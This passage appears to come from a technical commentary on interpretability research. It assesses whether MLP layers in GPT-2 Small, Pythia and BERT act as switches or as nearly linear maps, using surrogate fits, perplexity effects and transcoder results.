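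Balogh later ran an automated search of all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small for groups of neurons that fire together, and found no strong ones outside the last layer. The search missed the group that Balogh had found by hand in the last layer, so it can't rule out similar groups elsewhere. The two papers also report different rates for how often neuron 2123 is on. With a cut-off of 0.1, the figure is 11.3% in one and 70.9% in the other. *Darkness Visible* ignores the sign of the activation, so it also counts GELU's dip below zero, but the figures still differ at a cut-off of 1.0 (6.2% and 11.3%), which the dip is too shallow to reach.

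Removing the last MLP from tokens where all seven neurons are on raises perplexity by 10%, so the MLP is useful there as measured by the loss, which models train on. *Darkness Visible* proposes skipping it on these tokens because it lowers the average probability of the correct token by 0.02. An MLP can lower this average and still improve perplexity because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. For example, if an MLP changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.03, the average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.415, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.86.

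### Is the remainder a switch or a smooth curve?

To support the idea of switching, Balogh tried to fit smooth curves to the surrogate's errors. On the 10% of tokens with the largest errors, polynomials of degree 2 to 7 explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Sorting the tokens into groups and fitting each group separately didn't help.

This is weak evidence for switches. Balogh reduced the input to 50 dimensions, and a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms. That is over three times the roughly 7,000 tokens available for fitting it. A cubic without cross terms would have few enough terms to fit, but it couldn't represent a product such as xy.

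Whipp tested for products directly by adding 16 of them to the exact linear surrogate. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, and the largest in 36 layers was 0.13. So a few products don't account for what the linear surrogate misses either, though a layer with thousands of neurons could compute thousands of different products.

Smooth functions can approximate networks well on simpler tasks. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, found that quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. Early in training, a linear function fitted almost as well. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit hardly changed, so the network came to rely on its non-linearity as it trained. Similarly, Liu (2026), in *MLP 2*, found that among toy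 networks trained to imitate another network, those with less linear MLPs usually had a lower loss.

### Can a layer of switches be nearly linear?

Balogh's two main findings seem to conflict, because a switch is about as non-linear as a function can be. The simplest counterexample needs two neurons:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Whenever z isn't zero, exactly one of the two neurons is on, yet their combined output is linear. The combined output of a larger group can also be linear. In modular addition, neurons double an angle by having each neuron with preferred angle φ write in the direction 2φ. If each wrote in the direction φ instead, its activations would be the same, but a large group with evenly spaced preferred angles would return a scaled copy of its input.

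We therefore can't judge how non-linear a layer is from its activation patterns alone. Balogh found the switching in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but Whipp measured an R² of 0.71 for that layer. By this measure it is more linear than layers 3 to 10, though outliers may inflate the figure.

The size of the MLP's output matters too. Suppose the output is a tenth as long as the residual vector it joins, at right angles to it, and impossible to predict with a linear map. A linear map can still explain 99% of the squared length of their sum. This probably accounts for much of the result in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), which scored whole layers, residual stream included, and found them close to perfectly linear in every model tested. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) scored only what the MLPs contribute in BERT, and there a linear map left 30–60% of the variance unexplained. (Linear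 scores for BERT's components go back at least to *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), although Balogh describes the 2026 measurements as the first systematic ones.)

A small output also limits how much a bad surrogate can worsen the model's predictions. Balogh gives this as one reason that middle layers can be replaced with little effect on predictions, but notes that this explanation doesn't hold for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B.

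Some measurements of linearity can't detect conjunctions because they vary only one input at a time. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. They then varied one input feature, held the others fixed, and plotted the effect on one output feature. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% were neither. Their training method, which encourages each output feature to depend on few input features, also made the curves somewhat straighter.

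The AND gate ReLU(x + y − 1) can produce both of the common shapes. If y is fixed at 1, the output is a straight line for positive x, and if y is fixed at 0, it is flat until x reaches 1 and then rises. The product xy is a straight line in x for every fixed value of y, so a layer made entirely of such products would score 100% on this test, even though its output would depend only on combinations of features.

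*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to separate the linear part of an MLP's work from the non-linear part. It describes networks that imitate the MLPs of Pythia-160M with a large set of rarely active units. Adding a linear map alongside those units improved the imitation without making the units harder to interpret. The linear map can handle what is common to most tokens, leaving the units to handle the exceptions.

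Those exceptions can be important and still have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a conjunction matters on one token in 1,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 3 nats, which divides the probability of the right answer by about 20. The average loss rises by only 0.003, and perplexity by 0.3%.

Google DeepMind's team studied athletes' names in Pythia-2.8B, where layer 3 is one of the five MLP layers that combine first names with surnames. Layer 3 is also the only layer of that model in which Balogh's gate slightly improved perplexity while sending some tokens to a linear map. Few tokens in Wikipedia text are athletes' surnames, so this result is equally compatible with the gate keeping the MLP for those names and with the model no longer predicting the correct sport for some of the athletes. Measuring the loss on the names themselves, with and without the linear map,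 would distinguish these possibilities.
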